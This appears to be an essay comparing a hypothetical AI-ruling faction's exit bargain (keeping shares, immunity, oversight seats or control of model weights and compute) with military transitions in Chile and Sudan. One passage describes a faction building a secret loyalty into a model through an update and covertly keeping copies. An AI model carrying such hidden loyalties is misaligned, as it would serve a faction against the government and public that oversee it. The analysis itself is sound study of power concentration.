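# Retained control of AI systems as the price of giving up power, compared with military command autonomy

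## Exit bargains, reserved military powers and control of an AI system

In an exit bargain, a ruling group (the outgoing faction) agrees to give up power in return for something it receives or keeps (the exit price). Political scientists know these bargains mostly from countries where soldiers or dictators handed power to elected governments. Outgoing factions there have secured amnesties, reserved seats in parliament and, quite often, an army that the new government did not fully command.

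A group that rules through AI keeps its hold on a state by using AI systems for work that once took thousands of police officers, officials and soldiers. If such a group agreed to step down, its obvious requests would include shares in the company that builds the systems, a promise that no court will try its members, and places on whatever body supervises AI afterwards. It might also ask to keep the systems themselves, or enough control over them to feel safe. No one has negotiated an exit of this kind, so the evidence is all by analogy, from armies and parties that gave up government and from companies and states that have bargained over who controls a technology. These analogies are loose in places.

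### Why rulers negotiate, and why talks fail

A dictator's allies can jail or kill him, and a new clique can take the wealth of families that grew rich under the old one. Because of these risks, the political scientists Albertus and Menaldo think in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, powerful people sometimes prefer a democracy on their own terms to the dictatorship they already have. Some open talks while they are still strong, while others do so because an economic crisis or a well-organised opposition leaves them little choice.

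Members of a ruling group seldom agree about exit bargains. The terms for the two camps, hardliners and softliners, owe much to O'Donnell and Schmitter's *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986). Hardliners want to keep power, while softliners expect the regime to need some kind of opening and would rather shape it than have it forced on them. An earlier working paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, attributes the difference to attitudes to risk, with hardliners insensitive to it and moderates averse to it. In that analysis, what a member gains or loses by breaking ranks also depends on how many colleagues do the same. The concessions a ruling group receives for giving up power therefore probably also help softliners persuade nervous colleagues. It is unclear whether a small faction that relies on machines would split in the same way, since it would contain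 fewer people whose cooperation was needed.

Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both want one. Suppose an opposition leader promises a general that nobody will put him on trial if he gives up power. Once the general leaves, the leader commands the police and the general's victims can vote, so the leader has more to lose by keeping the promise than by breaking it. The general can foresee this, so he stays, even if the leader meant every word. This is the commitment problem, in which a bargain is hard to strike because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

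Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, add that the promise must also bind people who never made it. Elections bring in parties that took no part in the talks and have even less reason to honour the terms. On this reading, Muammar Gaddafi had no good reason to believe the offers of asylum he received in 2011, so it was not irrational to turn them down, even though Libyans killed him a few months later.

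### Protection and threat

When an army answers only to its own commanders, a new government that arrests the outgoing general risks being overthrown by his former colleagues. The government knows this and leaves him alone. The outgoing faction's safety then no longer depends on anyone's goodwill, so a bargain that would have failed can go through.

But the soldiers can act even if no promise is broken. A battalion that could stop the arrest of a general could also arrest the president, so no arrangement can give the outgoing faction only the power to protect itself. The balance between protection and threat depends on how easily the force can strike and what its commanders stand to gain, which one can write down as a small calculation.

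An army's withdrawal from government does not by itself keep it from returning. Rouquie (1982), in *Demilitarization and the Institutionalization of Military-Dominated Polities in Latin America*, counted twelve of twenty republics under military leaders who had taken power by force in 1954, and only one, Paraguay, by the middle of 1961. Between March 1962 and June 1966, soldiers ended civilian regimes in nine countries. These counts are weak evidence about exit bargains, because revolutions and assassinations had removed most of the leaders in power in 1954, and few of them had negotiated anything.

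Myanmar is a better test because the army there wrote the terms. The 2008 constitution allowed competitive elections but guaranteed the army posts in the cabinet and enough seats in parliament to block any amendment (Self 2022, *Bounded Democratization*). The National League for Democracy, the main opposition party, won the election of November 2015 and took office. It could pass laws and propose policies, but it could not carry them out in the areas the military ran, which included three key ministries and the parts of the country in armed conflict (Fearon and Francois, *Elite-Initiated Democratization*). For about five years the guarantee worked, in the sense that the generals tolerated a government they distrusted. In February 2021, after the army's allied party had lost to the League for a third time, they took power back. Elected politicians had found a way around the clause that kept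 their leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency, but they had not managed to take away the army's seats or ministries.

Self argues more broadly that an army asks for less when it trusts a party that looks likely to survive the transition and win elections. The officers can then leave power without rewriting the rules. Otherwise, they limit who may stand for office, how votes turn into seats and how the winners share power. Using 525 regime transitions and his own measure of these limits, Self finds that the limits increase as trusted parties get weaker. An AI faction with sympathetic successors might likewise settle for much less than control of its systems.

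### Prerogatives, reserved domains and command autonomy

Military prerogatives are the powers that an army keeps over its own affairs, or over government, after a return to civilian rule. Alfred Stepan's 1988 work is the standard reference. In Self's summary, Stepan held that democratisation could not last where soldiers and civilians seriously contested these prerogatives.

A reserved domain is an area of policy that elected officials may not control although they hold office, such as the Burmese army's ministries. The term comes from Valenzuela's essay *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990; final version 1992). Valenzuela separates installing an elected government from the later work of making democracy function, and argues that what helps with the first can wreck the second. Guarantees to the old rulers, including military autonomy, ease the handover but later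 become obstacles that somebody has to remove, at some risk. He also warns against treating a lack of conflict as success, because elected governments may follow one another for years simply by never challenging the people outside their control.

Command autonomy is narrower. It means that the army's leaders, not elected officials, decide who commands the army and how it is run. *Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America* (Pion-Berlin, 1992) gives a usable scale for the degree of autonomy in promoting senior officers. Autonomy is high where the army draws up its own lists and the president only ratifies them. It is lower where the army must offer several names for the president to choose from and the senate to confirm, and lower still where the president can reject the army's candidates and put forward others.

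Pion-Berlin's main distinction is between professional and political autonomy. Professional, or institutional, autonomy is an army's independence in soldiering matters such as training, doctrine and junior promotions. Political autonomy is its resistance to civilian control, up to taking over decisions that belong to the government. An army may use its autonomy defensively, to keep politicians out of its core work, or offensively, to take powers from them. Samuel Huntington argued that a self-contained professional army would naturally stay subordinate. Pion-Berlin finds no support for this in Latin America and suspects that such an army may even be less subordinate.

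He then rated armies in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay as low, medium or high in autonomy on twelve issues. All five scored high on junior promotions, but only Brazil's scored high on senior ones, so full command autonomy was uncommon. Civilians had also cut the size of the forces in three countries, by 49 per cent in Argentina between 1983 and 1987. Yet on human rights, which concerned whether courts could try officers for abuses, four of the five armies scored high and Argentina's scored medium. That is plainly a political matter, and the one an outgoing faction most needs to settle.

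The ratings are rough, as Pion-Berlin concedes, and several of the Chilean ones are missing because that transition had only just happened. But the pattern is plausible. Brazil's generals, who could point to an economic boom and managed their own departure, kept the most autonomy, while Argentina's junta, which had failed at the economy and lost the Falklands war, kept the least.

### Constitutions that outgoing rulers wrote

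An outgoing faction can also try to protect itself by drafting a constitution before it leaves. The constitution can give the faction's supporters extra seats, forbid retroactive punishment, have soldiers tried only in military courts, or let the army choose its own chiefs, as in Chile. It can also require majorities for any amendment that are too large for anyone to assemble.

Albertus and Menaldo tested whether this works. Their 2014 article records the fate of the last dictator before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 cases the new democracy started under a constitution that the dictatorship had made. Five of those 54 dictators, about 9 per cent, suffered exile, prison or death. In the other 59 cases, where the democracy wrote its own constitution or went back to an older democratic one, 14 dictators did, about 24 per cent. The gap remains after statistical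 controls for the dictator's age, time in office and route to power, and for the country's income, civil wars and foreign conflicts.

Strong dictators may be good both at imposing constitutions and at staying out of prison, which would produce the same gap even if the constitution did nothing. To address this, Albertus and Menaldo use only the part of the variation that they can trace to two older facts: how long the country had existed as an organised state and whether the dictatorship had an effective legislature. The effect remains when they do. They also list powerful rulers who imposed no constitution and suffered for it, such as Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, and weak ones who left one behind and were fine, such as B. J. Habibie in Indonesia. This evidence helps, but an old and capable state might protect a former ruler in other ways too, so the causal claim is less secure than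 the raw gap.

A bigger limit is that the data cover only the first year after each ruler leaves office, to exclude punishment for anything he did later. South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan, who left in 1988, so counts as unpunished. A court sentenced him to death in 1996 for mutiny, insurrection and bribery. The authorities commuted the sentence the next year, and two decades later he was living in a mansion in Seoul and had repaid about a quarter of the roughly $200 million in bribes that the supreme court had ordered him to return.

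A democracy would keep such a constitution partly because of the amendment rules, and partly because a government that ignores one clause makes everyone else wonder which clause is next. The possibility of force is another reason, since a written guarantee gives officers and their allies a common signal. If the government breaks the guarantee, they know that the others have seen it too, and they can act together.

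In the later book, which covers a longer period and uses a different coding, 80 of 122 transitions between 1800 and 2006 (66 per cent) began under a constitution inherited from a dictatorship, and 26 of those democracies later discarded it. Albertus and Menaldo find that serious reform usually came after the old regime's leading figures had died, when the survivors found it harder to coordinate. These guarantees have therefore tended to weaken as the people behind them died, even without a sunset clause, a term that ends a guarantee on a fixed date or when a stated condition is met. A guarantee that rests on software may not weaken in the same way, because a faction's heirs can inherit the software.

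### What it means to keep an AI system

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Running the model requires chips, data centres to house them and electricity to power them, together called compute. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, whether or not its maker agrees.

Most customers of the leading models do not have the weights. The maker, or a cloud company working with it, hosts the model on its own machines, and customers send requests over a network and get answers back. The host can also update the model by swapping in new weights or rewriting the standing instructions that go with each request, and users may not notice.

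Control of an AI system therefore consists of four powers, which different people can hold. For example, a tax ministry might check returns with a model that the outgoing faction built.

- **Running** the model takes the weights and compute.
- **Changing** it takes access to the weights, or to the instructions around them, and people who know what they are doing.
- **Copying** it takes only a chance to read the files and somewhere to store them.
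- **Switching it off** takes no weights at all. The owner of the data centre can do it.

If the ministry moves the model to its own data centre but still takes updates from the faction's engineers, it can run the model and switch it off. The faction can still change the model, and could use an update to build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. If the faction keeps hosting the model, it has all four powers and the ministry can only log in and use it. Unlike a general who hands over his tanks, the faction could also hand over everything and still secretly keep a copy. It could not then interrupt the ministry's tax audits, but with enough compute it could run the same model for its own purposes, and the ministry would have a hard time proving that the copy existed.

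An outgoing faction retains control of an AI system if it keeps any of the powers to run, change, copy or switch off the system. Such powers blur Pion-Berlin's line between professional and political autonomy. If ministries act on a model's output, whoever maintains the model can influence what they do. Yet maintenance also seems like a technical job to leave to specialists, much as governments left junior promotions to the colonels. An outgoing faction could therefore ask for the maintenance contract and plausibly describe it as a professional matter.

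### Four candidate prices

| Price | What the outgoing faction keeps | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained equity | Shares in the AI company and the income from them, perhaps with voting control (the power to decide company matters) | Tax, expropriation or a forced sale |
| Immunity | Freedom from prosecution for acts in office | Repeal, or a court ruling against it |
| Seats on oversight bodies | Votes or vetoes over the rules for AI | Abolishing the body, or adding members to it |
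| Control of weights and compute | One or more of the four powers over the system itself | Finding every copy, or cutting off the compute |

Equity, immunity and oversight seats all depend on the new government continuing to respect its own laws, so on their own they do not solve the commitment problem. Control of weights and compute does not depend on this, and it works like an army outside civilian command, with the same threat.

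The historical data cannot settle how much this matters. Albertus and Menaldo count military influence after the transition among the ways in which inherited constitutions protect former dictators, so their numbers don't separate the effect of the constitutional text from the effect of military power. If the text provided most of the protection, an AI faction could be reasonably safe with immunity and some shares, and a successor would have no reason to let it keep a working system. If military power did, the faction's hardliners will regard everything else they are offered as worthless and hold out for the weights.

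The four concessions offered for giving up power also overlap. A shareholder with enough votes can appoint the managers who hold the model's weights, so a bargain that mentions only equity may also let the shareholder keep control of the AI system.

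## Chile, 1988–2019: an army that kept its commander, its income and its veto

Pion-Berlin's ratings came too early to cover Chile fully, but the record is now much longer. Chile's armed forces left government with many guarantees, and the army twice threatened force to protect its commander. Most of the guarantees were gone by 2005, but the forces kept their private income until 2019.

General Augusto Pinochet had ruled since the coup of 11 September 1973, which overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. His constitution of 1980 provided for a plebiscite in which Chileans would accept or reject a single candidate, named by the junta, for an eight-year term as president. The junta named Pinochet, and in October 1988 he lost by 55 per cent to 43. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, think he accepted the result partly because his government had insisted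 for years that everyone must obey the constitution. The economy also depended on foreign trade and investment, and could not easily have survived sanctions. The constitution now required an open election in 1989.

### What the armed forces kept

Pinochet had lost the vote, but the army remained undefeated. The Concertación, the coalition of centre and left parties that had campaigned against him, therefore dismissed calls for his resignation as unrealistic, according to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*, a history from the US Library of Congress. The coalition also had reason to bargain quickly, because until the handover the four-member junta could amend the constitution with voters' approval. Afterwards, amendments would have to pass a Congress that included senators chosen by the old government.

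The talks produced fifty-four amendments, and 85.7 per cent of voters approved them on 30 July 1989. This is where the armed forces stood when Patricio Aylwin, the Concertación's candidate, became president in March 1990:

| Reserved power | Terms in March 1990 | Effect of the 1989 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Command of the army | Pinochet could stay as commander until March 1998 | None |
| Tenure of the other commanders | Fixed terms; the president could dismiss a commander only with the consent of the National Security Council | Rule unchanged |
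| National Security Council | Four civilians, including the president, and the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police | One civilian added, which ended the military majority; powers reduced to giving advice |
| Appointed senators | Nine, four of them former commanders, plus a seat for life for any president who had served six years | Nine kept, but elected seats rose from 26 to 38 |
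| Copper money | A tenth of the yearly revenue of Codelco, the state copper company, outside the ordinary budget | None |
| Ordinary defence budget | Never below the 1989 level, adjusted for inflation | Gained the protection of a special law |
| Promotions and retirements | Commanders proposed the names | Gained the protection of the same law |
| Amnesty of 1978 | No trials for most crimes of the regime's first years | None |

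The opposition could accept or refuse the government's proposals but not alter them. Its main gains were in ordinary party politics. The reforms lifted the ban on Marxist parties, and constitutional amendments no longer needed the votes of two successive Congresses. The junta had designed the constitution for a Pinochet victory, and after his defeat it wanted more protection for the armed forces. It got an amendment that put their promotions, training and finances under a law that Congress could change only with four-sevenths of its members. *You Win Some, You Lose Some* (2007), an article on these reforms, concludes that they left the military more independent of civilians than the 1980 text had.

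The junta then wrote the special law alone and issued it twelve days before the handover. Agüero (2003), in *30 años después*, therefore denies that Chile had a negotiated transition, since the talks never reached the fundamentals.

These arrangements also protected one another. To dismiss a commander, the president needed a majority of the National Security Council, so at least one commander had to vote against a colleague. Montes and Vial note that the commanders were in practice irremovable. Changing the rule required a large majority in both houses of Congress. In December 1989 the Concertación won most of the elected seats in both houses, but the appointed senators kept it from controlling the Senate. The electoral law also favoured the right, because the leading list took both seats in a district only if it doubled the runner-up's vote. Aylwin asked Congress for the power to dismiss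 commanders and retire officers, and Congress refused.

### The troop alert of 1990 and the show of force of 1993

Both crises began with a scandal over cheques. The army had paid several million dollars for a company in which Pinochet's son was a partner, and in October 1990 the lower house of Congress set up a commission to find out why. The government hoped the scandal would push Pinochet out. Weeks's *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military* reconstructs what followed, partly from interviews with the two men who settled it.

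Pinochet was considering a negotiated retirement, and on 19 December 1990 he sent an aide, General Jorge Ballerino, to see the defence minister, Patricio Rojas. Rojas demanded Pinochet's immediate resignation, and Ballerino refused. That evening, without warning ministers, Pinochet called every soldier in the country to barracks, a step that traditionally comes before a battle and often before a coup. His deputy told Rojas that it was an exercise in "security, readiness and coordination". Soldiers in Argentina had rebelled sixteen days earlier.

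Aylwin could have called the National Security Council, but a tied vote there would have made the government look helpless. Instead Ballerino and Enrique Correa, a Socialist minister, settled the matter privately, excluding Rojas. They agreed that Pinochet would not have to testify and that the commission's report would confirm he had known of nothing illegal. The file went to the State Defence Council, the government's lawyers, where both sides expected it to stay for years. Weeks judges that the government gave in to every demand. Pinochet stayed in command for another seven years.

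The file came back sooner than expected, in April 1993, when the state's lawyers decided they had enough evidence to go to court. *La Nación*, a newspaper close to the government, reported that serving generals would have to testify. Pinochet believed the government had broken a deal. Officers were also angry about papers on promotions, payments and foreign postings that had piled up at the defence ministry. They saw the delay as an attempt to spread discontent in the ranks, though Marcos Sánchez, the official in charge, blamed it on a small staff.

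On 28 May, while Aylwin was travelling in northern Europe, the army's generals met in their building opposite the presidential palace. About forty commandos stood outside in camouflage with automatic rifles and bazookas. The episode is known as the *boinazo*, after their black berets (*boinas*).

Both sides told the public that nothing unusual was happening, and Correa and Ballerino negotiated again. The army got a working group to arrange private testimony for officers in human-rights cases and to speed up pending cases. The group was under the interior ministry rather than the defence ministry, which the army distrusted. Sánchez left his post the following month. After members of the government visited him, the judge in the cheque case declared that it was outside his jurisdiction. The government refused only to dismiss Rojas, a change the public would have noticed.

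Two years later the army resisted a court without moving troops into the capital. In May 1995 the Supreme Court sentenced Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, to seven years in prison for the murder of Orlando Letelier, Allende's ambassador to the United States, in Washington in 1976. The amnesty had excluded only that crime, because of foreign pressure. The army took Contreras to a naval hospital, said he had a hernia, and kept him out of prison for more than four months. By the time he entered prison, Aylwin's successor, Eduardo Frei, had ordered the state's lawyers to drop the cheque investigation, offered an 8 per cent rise in army pay (Pinochet had asked for at least 14), and agreed that army officers would guard the prisoner.

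### Did the army hold back?

*Subordinación militar al poder civil y “enclaves autoritarios” en Chile* (Martínez Sarrasague, 2008) finds that the military showed considerable restraint in the same years. The National Security Council met only fifteen times up to 2000 and never voted, and the commanders never used their right to summon it, even in 1990 and 1993. Martínez Sarrasague argues that officers valued a stable democracy and their own professional standing more than the full use of their powers, and that they ultimately failed to preserve their autonomy on the terms they had set.

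In Weeks's account, which stops in 1998, the army used official channels when little was at stake and bypassed them when something mattered. The air force, for example, accepted with little protest in 1998 that the government would postpone its new aircraft. But when a case threatened Pinochet or exposed officers to prosecution, the army used troop movements, private talks and the press. On this account, the Council went unused because it was less useful than a threat. Calling it would have meant admitting that the troop movements were not routine.

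The two accounts disagree more about what to count than about what happened. Martínez Sarrasague himself writes that the worst moments came from barracks revolts in the old Latin American style, not from any constitutional power. That weakens his case for restraint, since an army that gets its way by threats has little need of a formal vote. Weeks seems the better guide to the first eight years.

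Even under Aylwin, the army lost ground on money and promotions, though it prevailed when the courts threatened its commander or officers. Martínez Sarrasague's argument is strongest on money and promotions.

Martínez Sarrasague also claims that the guarantees did some good by ruling out purges and deep budget cuts, which pushed civilians towards negotiation. Country Studies offers a similar opinion about the first months. The claim is plausible, but he concedes that he cannot name a conflict that the guarantees prevented. He compares Chile with Argentina, where four army rebellions followed deep cuts and trials. But the Argentine army had also just lost a war and was divided by infighting, so the comparison shows little about the effect of written guarantees.

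### How the guarantees wore away

The army's first losses came through its own rules. The law forbade the government to cut defence spending below the 1989 level, adjusted for inflation, and Aylwin's ministers spent that amount and no more. Because the economy was growing, defence spending fell from 2.70 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 1.83 per cent in 1994, and its share of the budget fell from 15.60 to 10.25 per cent, according to defence ministry figures in Martínez Sarrasague.

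Promotions went much the same way. Commanders proposed the names, but the president had to sign the decree, and the drafters seem not to have considered that he might refuse. Aylwin refused to sign for an officer accused of human-rights abuses. According to Agüero, Pinochet took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which his own constitution had created, and it sided with the president. From then on, a president could block an officer's promotion until his juniors overtook him and he had to retire. No officer implicated in abuses was promoted under Aylwin.

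The old commanders were leaving as well. The navy's chief retired in the first months of the new government and the air force's in 1991. In 1994, after a court convicted seventeen policemen in a murder case, Frei asked the head of the national police, Rodolfo Stange, to resign. Stange refused, as the constitution allowed, and stayed until 1995. Pinochet left the army in March 1998, when his eight years ran out. Frei thus became the first president since the handover to have appointed all the commanders.

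Even so, the arrangement looked solid that spring. Pinochet took his seat as a senator for life, and some deputies from Frei's own party tried to impeach him. Army officers lobbied hard against the impeachment, Frei also opposed it, and on 9 April the lower house rejected it by 62 votes to 55.

London police arrested Pinochet that October. The commanders protested, but they moved no troops and left the matter to the Chilean government, which was arguing for his return on grounds of immunity and sovereignty. Agüero thinks the old balance collapsed with the arrest, because the army lost two allies at about the same time.

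The political right was one ally. Its presidential candidate in 1999, Joaquín Lavín, needed voters from the centre, so he avoided mentioning Pinochet and met relatives of people who had disappeared under the dictatorship. He came within about three points of winning.

The other ally was the judiciary. Elected governments had been promoting more democratically minded judges for years, and courts increasingly held that they had to investigate a crime before they could apply the amnesty to it. The Supreme Court then went further, reasoning that a disappearance was a crime still in progress if nobody had found the victim's remains, so an amnesty for past crimes could not cover it. This narrowed the amnesty without repealing it. Unlike South Africa's later amnesty, the decree had set no conditions for the people it protected, so until then few of them had had any reason to disclose what they knew.

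Investigations now reached serving officers. Pinochet's successor, General Ricardo Izurieta, cooperated and helped the courts identify officers who had worked for the secret police. The army joined talks with human-rights lawyers, and in 2001 President Ricardo Lagos announced the whereabouts of 180 of the disappeared. The military's report disappointed many people because it covered few cases. Pinochet came home, lost his immunity and faced charges until an appeals court found him mentally unfit for trial.

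A constitutional reform in 2005 removed most of the military's remaining powers from the constitution. It abolished the appointed and lifetime senators, let the president dismiss commanders, and made the National Security Council a purely advisory body that officers could no longer summon. It also transferred the armed forces' role as guarantors of the constitutional order to all state institutions. The commanders put up little resistance. For fifteen years the main obstacle had been the right's votes in Congress, and Montes and Vial argue that reform in Chile generally followed shifts in political interest more than principle or will.

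### The copper law

The military still received copper money after all of this had ended. The law dated from 1958, but the military government had added a guaranteed minimum, and the treasury had to make up the difference if Codelco's sales fell short. There was no maximum, so the army received more when copper prices were high. Grimes and Pion-Berlin, in *Power Relations, Coalitions, and Rent Control*, put copper at an average of 29 per cent of the military budget between 2000 and 2016. The peak was 53 per cent in 2006, the year after the constitutional reform.

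Income of this kind weakens a government's control over the armed forces because ministers can threaten to withhold only part of their money. Civilians also did not authorise or check how the armed forces spent this income. Grimes and Pion-Berlin attribute the law's survival to right-wing parties that voted together to defend it, and contrast Chile with Ecuador, where the army had no such allies and lost its oil revenue in 2008.

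In their July 2019 article, they counted Chilean reform as a failure. Later that year Congress repealed the copper law through Law 21.174. Contreras and Salazar Pizarro (2020) report in *Desconstitucionalizar para democratizar* that major weapons and military infrastructure now depend on public funds and on four-year plans set by the defence ministry. They note that the armed forces still have a good deal of autonomy. The 1990 law still gives commanders wide discretion over careers, military courts still exist, and the separate pension system for the armed forces and police costs the state close to 1 per cent of GDP a year.

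### Why the guarantees could erode

Officers' retirement mattered a great deal in Chile because the army's threat was so closely tied to individuals. The alerts of 1990 and 1993 protected Pinochet and his son, while the whole army bore the consequences. Similarly, the United States blocked most arms sales while Contreras was free, so sheltering one retired general held up modernisation when all three services were buying new equipment.

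Unlike Pinochet, Izurieta had no family business to hide. He wanted a modern army with a decent public reputation, and the old cases stood in his way. An AI system would have no such motive. The eight-year limit on Pinochet's command put an end date on the most dangerous part of the bargain, although the generals had probably meant it as a generous term.

Pinochet's retirement did not end the guarantees by itself. A month after he left the army, officers could still help to defeat an impeachment. The position changed quickly only after his arrest abroad, which neither side had bargained over. Without the arrest, the guarantees might well have lasted longer, though the right's need for centre votes and the new judges were also weakening them.

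The army's funding followed a similar pattern. The government could hold down the ordinary budget early because ministers could see the figure and had to pay it. The copper fund was the last major guarantee to end, partly because ministers could not see its accounts and partly because ending it required outvoting the army's allies in Congress.

The army also had to find recruits every year. By the 1990s young Chileans were losing interest in military service, and Frei's government responded by calling for volunteers first, shortening some terms and offering grants and job training. The need for recruits gave the armed forces a reason to care what the public thought of them. But it is the weakest of these explanations, because soldiers went to barracks in December 1990 as Pinochet had ordered, and nothing in Weeks's account suggests that conscripts hesitated.

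## Sudan, 2019–2023: two armed forces with their own revenue

Chile had one army, which received copper money on top of a budget that ministers set. In Sudan, two forces agreed to share power with civilians in 2019, each with its own commander, companies and bank. Together they overthrew the civilians after 26 months, and about 18 months later they went to war with each other.

Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, had ruled since a coup in June 1989. After months of protests, his generals removed him on 11 April 2019 and formed a Transitional Military Council. Protesters stayed in the streets to demand civilian rule, and on 3 June security forces attacked them. Human Rights Watch blames the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) for the attack, which killed 120 people and injured more than 900. The generals then reached an agreement with the Forces of Freedom and Change, the coalition behind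 the protests.

### The constitutional charter of August 2019

The two sides signed a first version on 4 August 2019. International IDEA's *Draft Constitutional Charter for the 2019 Transitional Period* (2019) gives that version in English. The *Final Constitutional Charter for the 2019 Transitional Period* (2019), in Arabic, is dated 20 August.

The transition was to last 39 months and end in elections. An eleven-member Sovereignty Council (often called the Sovereign Council) became head of state and supreme commander of all the armed forces. The generals chose five members, the Forces of Freedom and Change chose five, and the two sides agreed on a civilian for the last seat. A member chosen by the generals would chair the council for the first 21 months, and a civilian for the remaining 18.

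The civilians had a six-to-five majority on the council, but they could not make a decision without the support of at least two soldiers. The council decided by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, which required eight of the eleven votes.

The Forces of Freedom and Change selected the prime minister, the economist Abdalla Hamdok, and drew up the list from which he chose most of his ministers. The council's military members named the ministers of defence and the interior. The charter made the transitional authorities as a whole responsible for reforming the state, but left the reform of "military bodies" to "military institutions". It treated the army and the RSF as a single national institution, but kept a separate law for each and did not require them to merge.

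Other clauses gave the generals reason to worry about the end of the transition. Crimes committed since 1989, including extrajudicial killings, had no statute of limitations, and an independent committee was to investigate the events of 3 June. Council members had immunity, but a simple majority of a planned legislature, which never met, could lift it. Nobody who sat on the council could stand in the elections that followed. A general who served out the full term would therefore have kept his troops but lost his seat and its immunity, with no legal way to win another seat.

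### Where the money came from

Al-Bashir had split the armed forces in 2013 by turning factions of the Janjaweed, militias from Darfur in western Sudan, into the RSF. According to *State Failure and Elite Capture of Sudan's Agrifood System*, he did so amid doubts that the army would keep supporting him, and he placed the new force under the intelligence service. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the RSF. Under the 2019 charter, the army's chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, chaired the Sovereignty Council with Hemedti as his deputy.

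The RSF had several sources of income. It took control of the Jebel Amer gold fields in Darfur in 2017, and a company run by Hemedti's family traded in gold. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates paid for Sudanese fighters, many of them from the RSF, in Yemen's war. The family also had interests in security, engineering and banking. Most of the army's outside income came from companies, many of them held through funds that were officially charities for soldiers.

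The fullest public map of these firms is the work of Cartier, Kahan and Zukin (2022), in *Breaking the Bank*, for C4ADS, a non-profit research group that investigates conflict and security. They called a firm state-controlled if the state, or a member of the networks of security men and officials around it, held at least 10 per cent of the shares or a seat on the board. They then combined three lists. The finance ministry under Hamdok had published an inventory of 263 firms, a government committee had seized shares in 126, and the researchers found 25 more through interviews and the press. The result was 408 firms. (The lists add up to 414, so a few firms presumably appear on more than one.)

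Although the report is about military control of the economy, its inventory also includes ordinary state enterprises and firms that the committee had taken from al-Bashir's associates. The 10 per cent threshold may also include companies in which soldiers had little say. But the inventory has poor data on banks, charities and government funds, which own many of the subsidiaries, and Cartier and colleagues suspect that somebody withheld the records. A 2020 Reuters report had mentioned 650 state-owned firms.

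In 2019, Omdurman National Bank was worth more than all the other banks on the Khartoum stock exchange combined. The central bank held most of Omdurman's shares until the end of 2018. In 2019 it sold its remaining 56 per cent stake to companies that looked private. Cartier and colleagues traced most of the buyers to army funds and the army's arms manufacturer, which brought the army's holding to about 86 per cent. They could not confirm that anyone had paid for the shares.

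Hemedti's side acquired a bank too. By September 2020 a new group of shareholders owned Al-Khaleej Bank, which had links to banks in the Gulf, Egypt, Turkey and Italy. Company documents connect 28 per cent of the shares to Hemedti's family, and the figure rises to 58 per cent if links based on web domains and a journalist's allegation are included. One shareholder was an Emirati company 49 per cent owned by his brother Abdelrahim, the RSF's deputy commander. The charter's ban on council members engaging in business while in office did not mention their brothers.

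Hemedti used such money to buy political loyalty. De Waal, in *Sudan*, describes the country's politics as a marketplace in which leaders pay for allegiance and these deals matter more than formal institutions. On that view, an agreement about council seats did not change what decided who held power. De Waal also expected Hemedti's payments to buy less loyalty over time.

### The civilians try to bring the companies under the treasury

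The charter gave Hamdok's cabinet legal authority to oversee public institutions and the companies connected to them. In June 2020 the government approved a plan to liquidate or privatise state firms, and the finance ministry set out to list them. Resistance from inside the state slowed the work. According to The Sentry (2021), an organisation that investigates corruption in war zones, the strongest opposition came from companies belonging to the army, the intelligence service and the police, which saw it as a threat to their institutions' financial autonomy. The ministry had published incomplete data by April 2021, and in August ministers were still asking for the rest.

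A second body, the Regime Dismantlement Committee, had civilian and military members and was meant to recover the assets al-Bashir's circle had taken. It issued more than five hundred decisions and seized companies and land, but mostly left the serving generals alone. Mohamed al-Faki, the civilian who led it in practice, said in August 2021 that investigating state institutions was not the committee's job. It did take two towers from Zadna, a farming and construction conglomerate owned by an army fund. Zadna's board is the only one on which Cartier and colleagues found both army and RSF representatives.

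By the autumn of 2021, the civilians had taken very little from either force. The generals could see an unfinished list of their companies and a committee that had begun to quarrel with them in public.

### The coup of October 2021

Under the original timetable, a civilian would have become chair of the council in May 2021. In October 2020, a peace agreement with several rebel movements restarted the 39-month transition, which left the new handover date unclear. Civilians expected to take the chair in November 2021, but counting 21 months from the peace agreement gives July 2022.

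Burhan and Hemedti staged a coup on 25 October 2021. Soldiers arrested Hamdok, most of the cabinet and at least twenty members of the Regime Dismantlement Committee. The generals blamed corruption and dysfunction among the civilians. Cartier and colleagues think attempts to dismantle the army's economic power led to the coup, and the arrests are consistent with this. But their evidence for the motive comes largely from press accounts, and generals who wanted only to keep the chair of the Sovereignty Council would have arrested many of the same people.

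Burhan then set up a new committee to review the old one's decisions, so the coup also gave the generals control of the assets that the civilians had recovered from al-Bashir's circle. Hamdok returned to office in November under a deal with Burhan and resigned in January 2022. Foreign donors had suspended aid, and protests continued even though security forces killed 99 people in the first months after the coup. According to Serekberhan, the military stayed in power through its control of the economy and support from abroad.

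### The framework agreement and the quarrel over merging

Few people would work with the government the generals had seized, and donors would not fund it. On 5 December 2022 Burhan and Hemedti signed a framework agreement with the Forces of Freedom and Change and other civilian groups. It provided for a civilian head of state, a two-year transition to elections, and a single professional army that would absorb the RSF and give up most commercial business. The signatories left the hardest subjects, including justice for past killings and reform of the armed forces, for later talks.

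The army wanted the merger finished in about two years, while the RSF asked for ten. They also disagreed about who would command the RSF in the meantime. Burhan's officers wanted it under the army chief, and Hemedti wanted to answer to the civilian head of state. The parties were supposed to sign a final agreement on 1 April 2023, postponed it to 6 April, and missed that date too. Both forces were bringing troops into the capital.

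Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. Each side says the other fired first. Reuters' *Millions of displaced Sudanese risk losing shelter as funds run low* (2026) lists the integration of the two forces among the issues behind the war.

### Deaths and displacement

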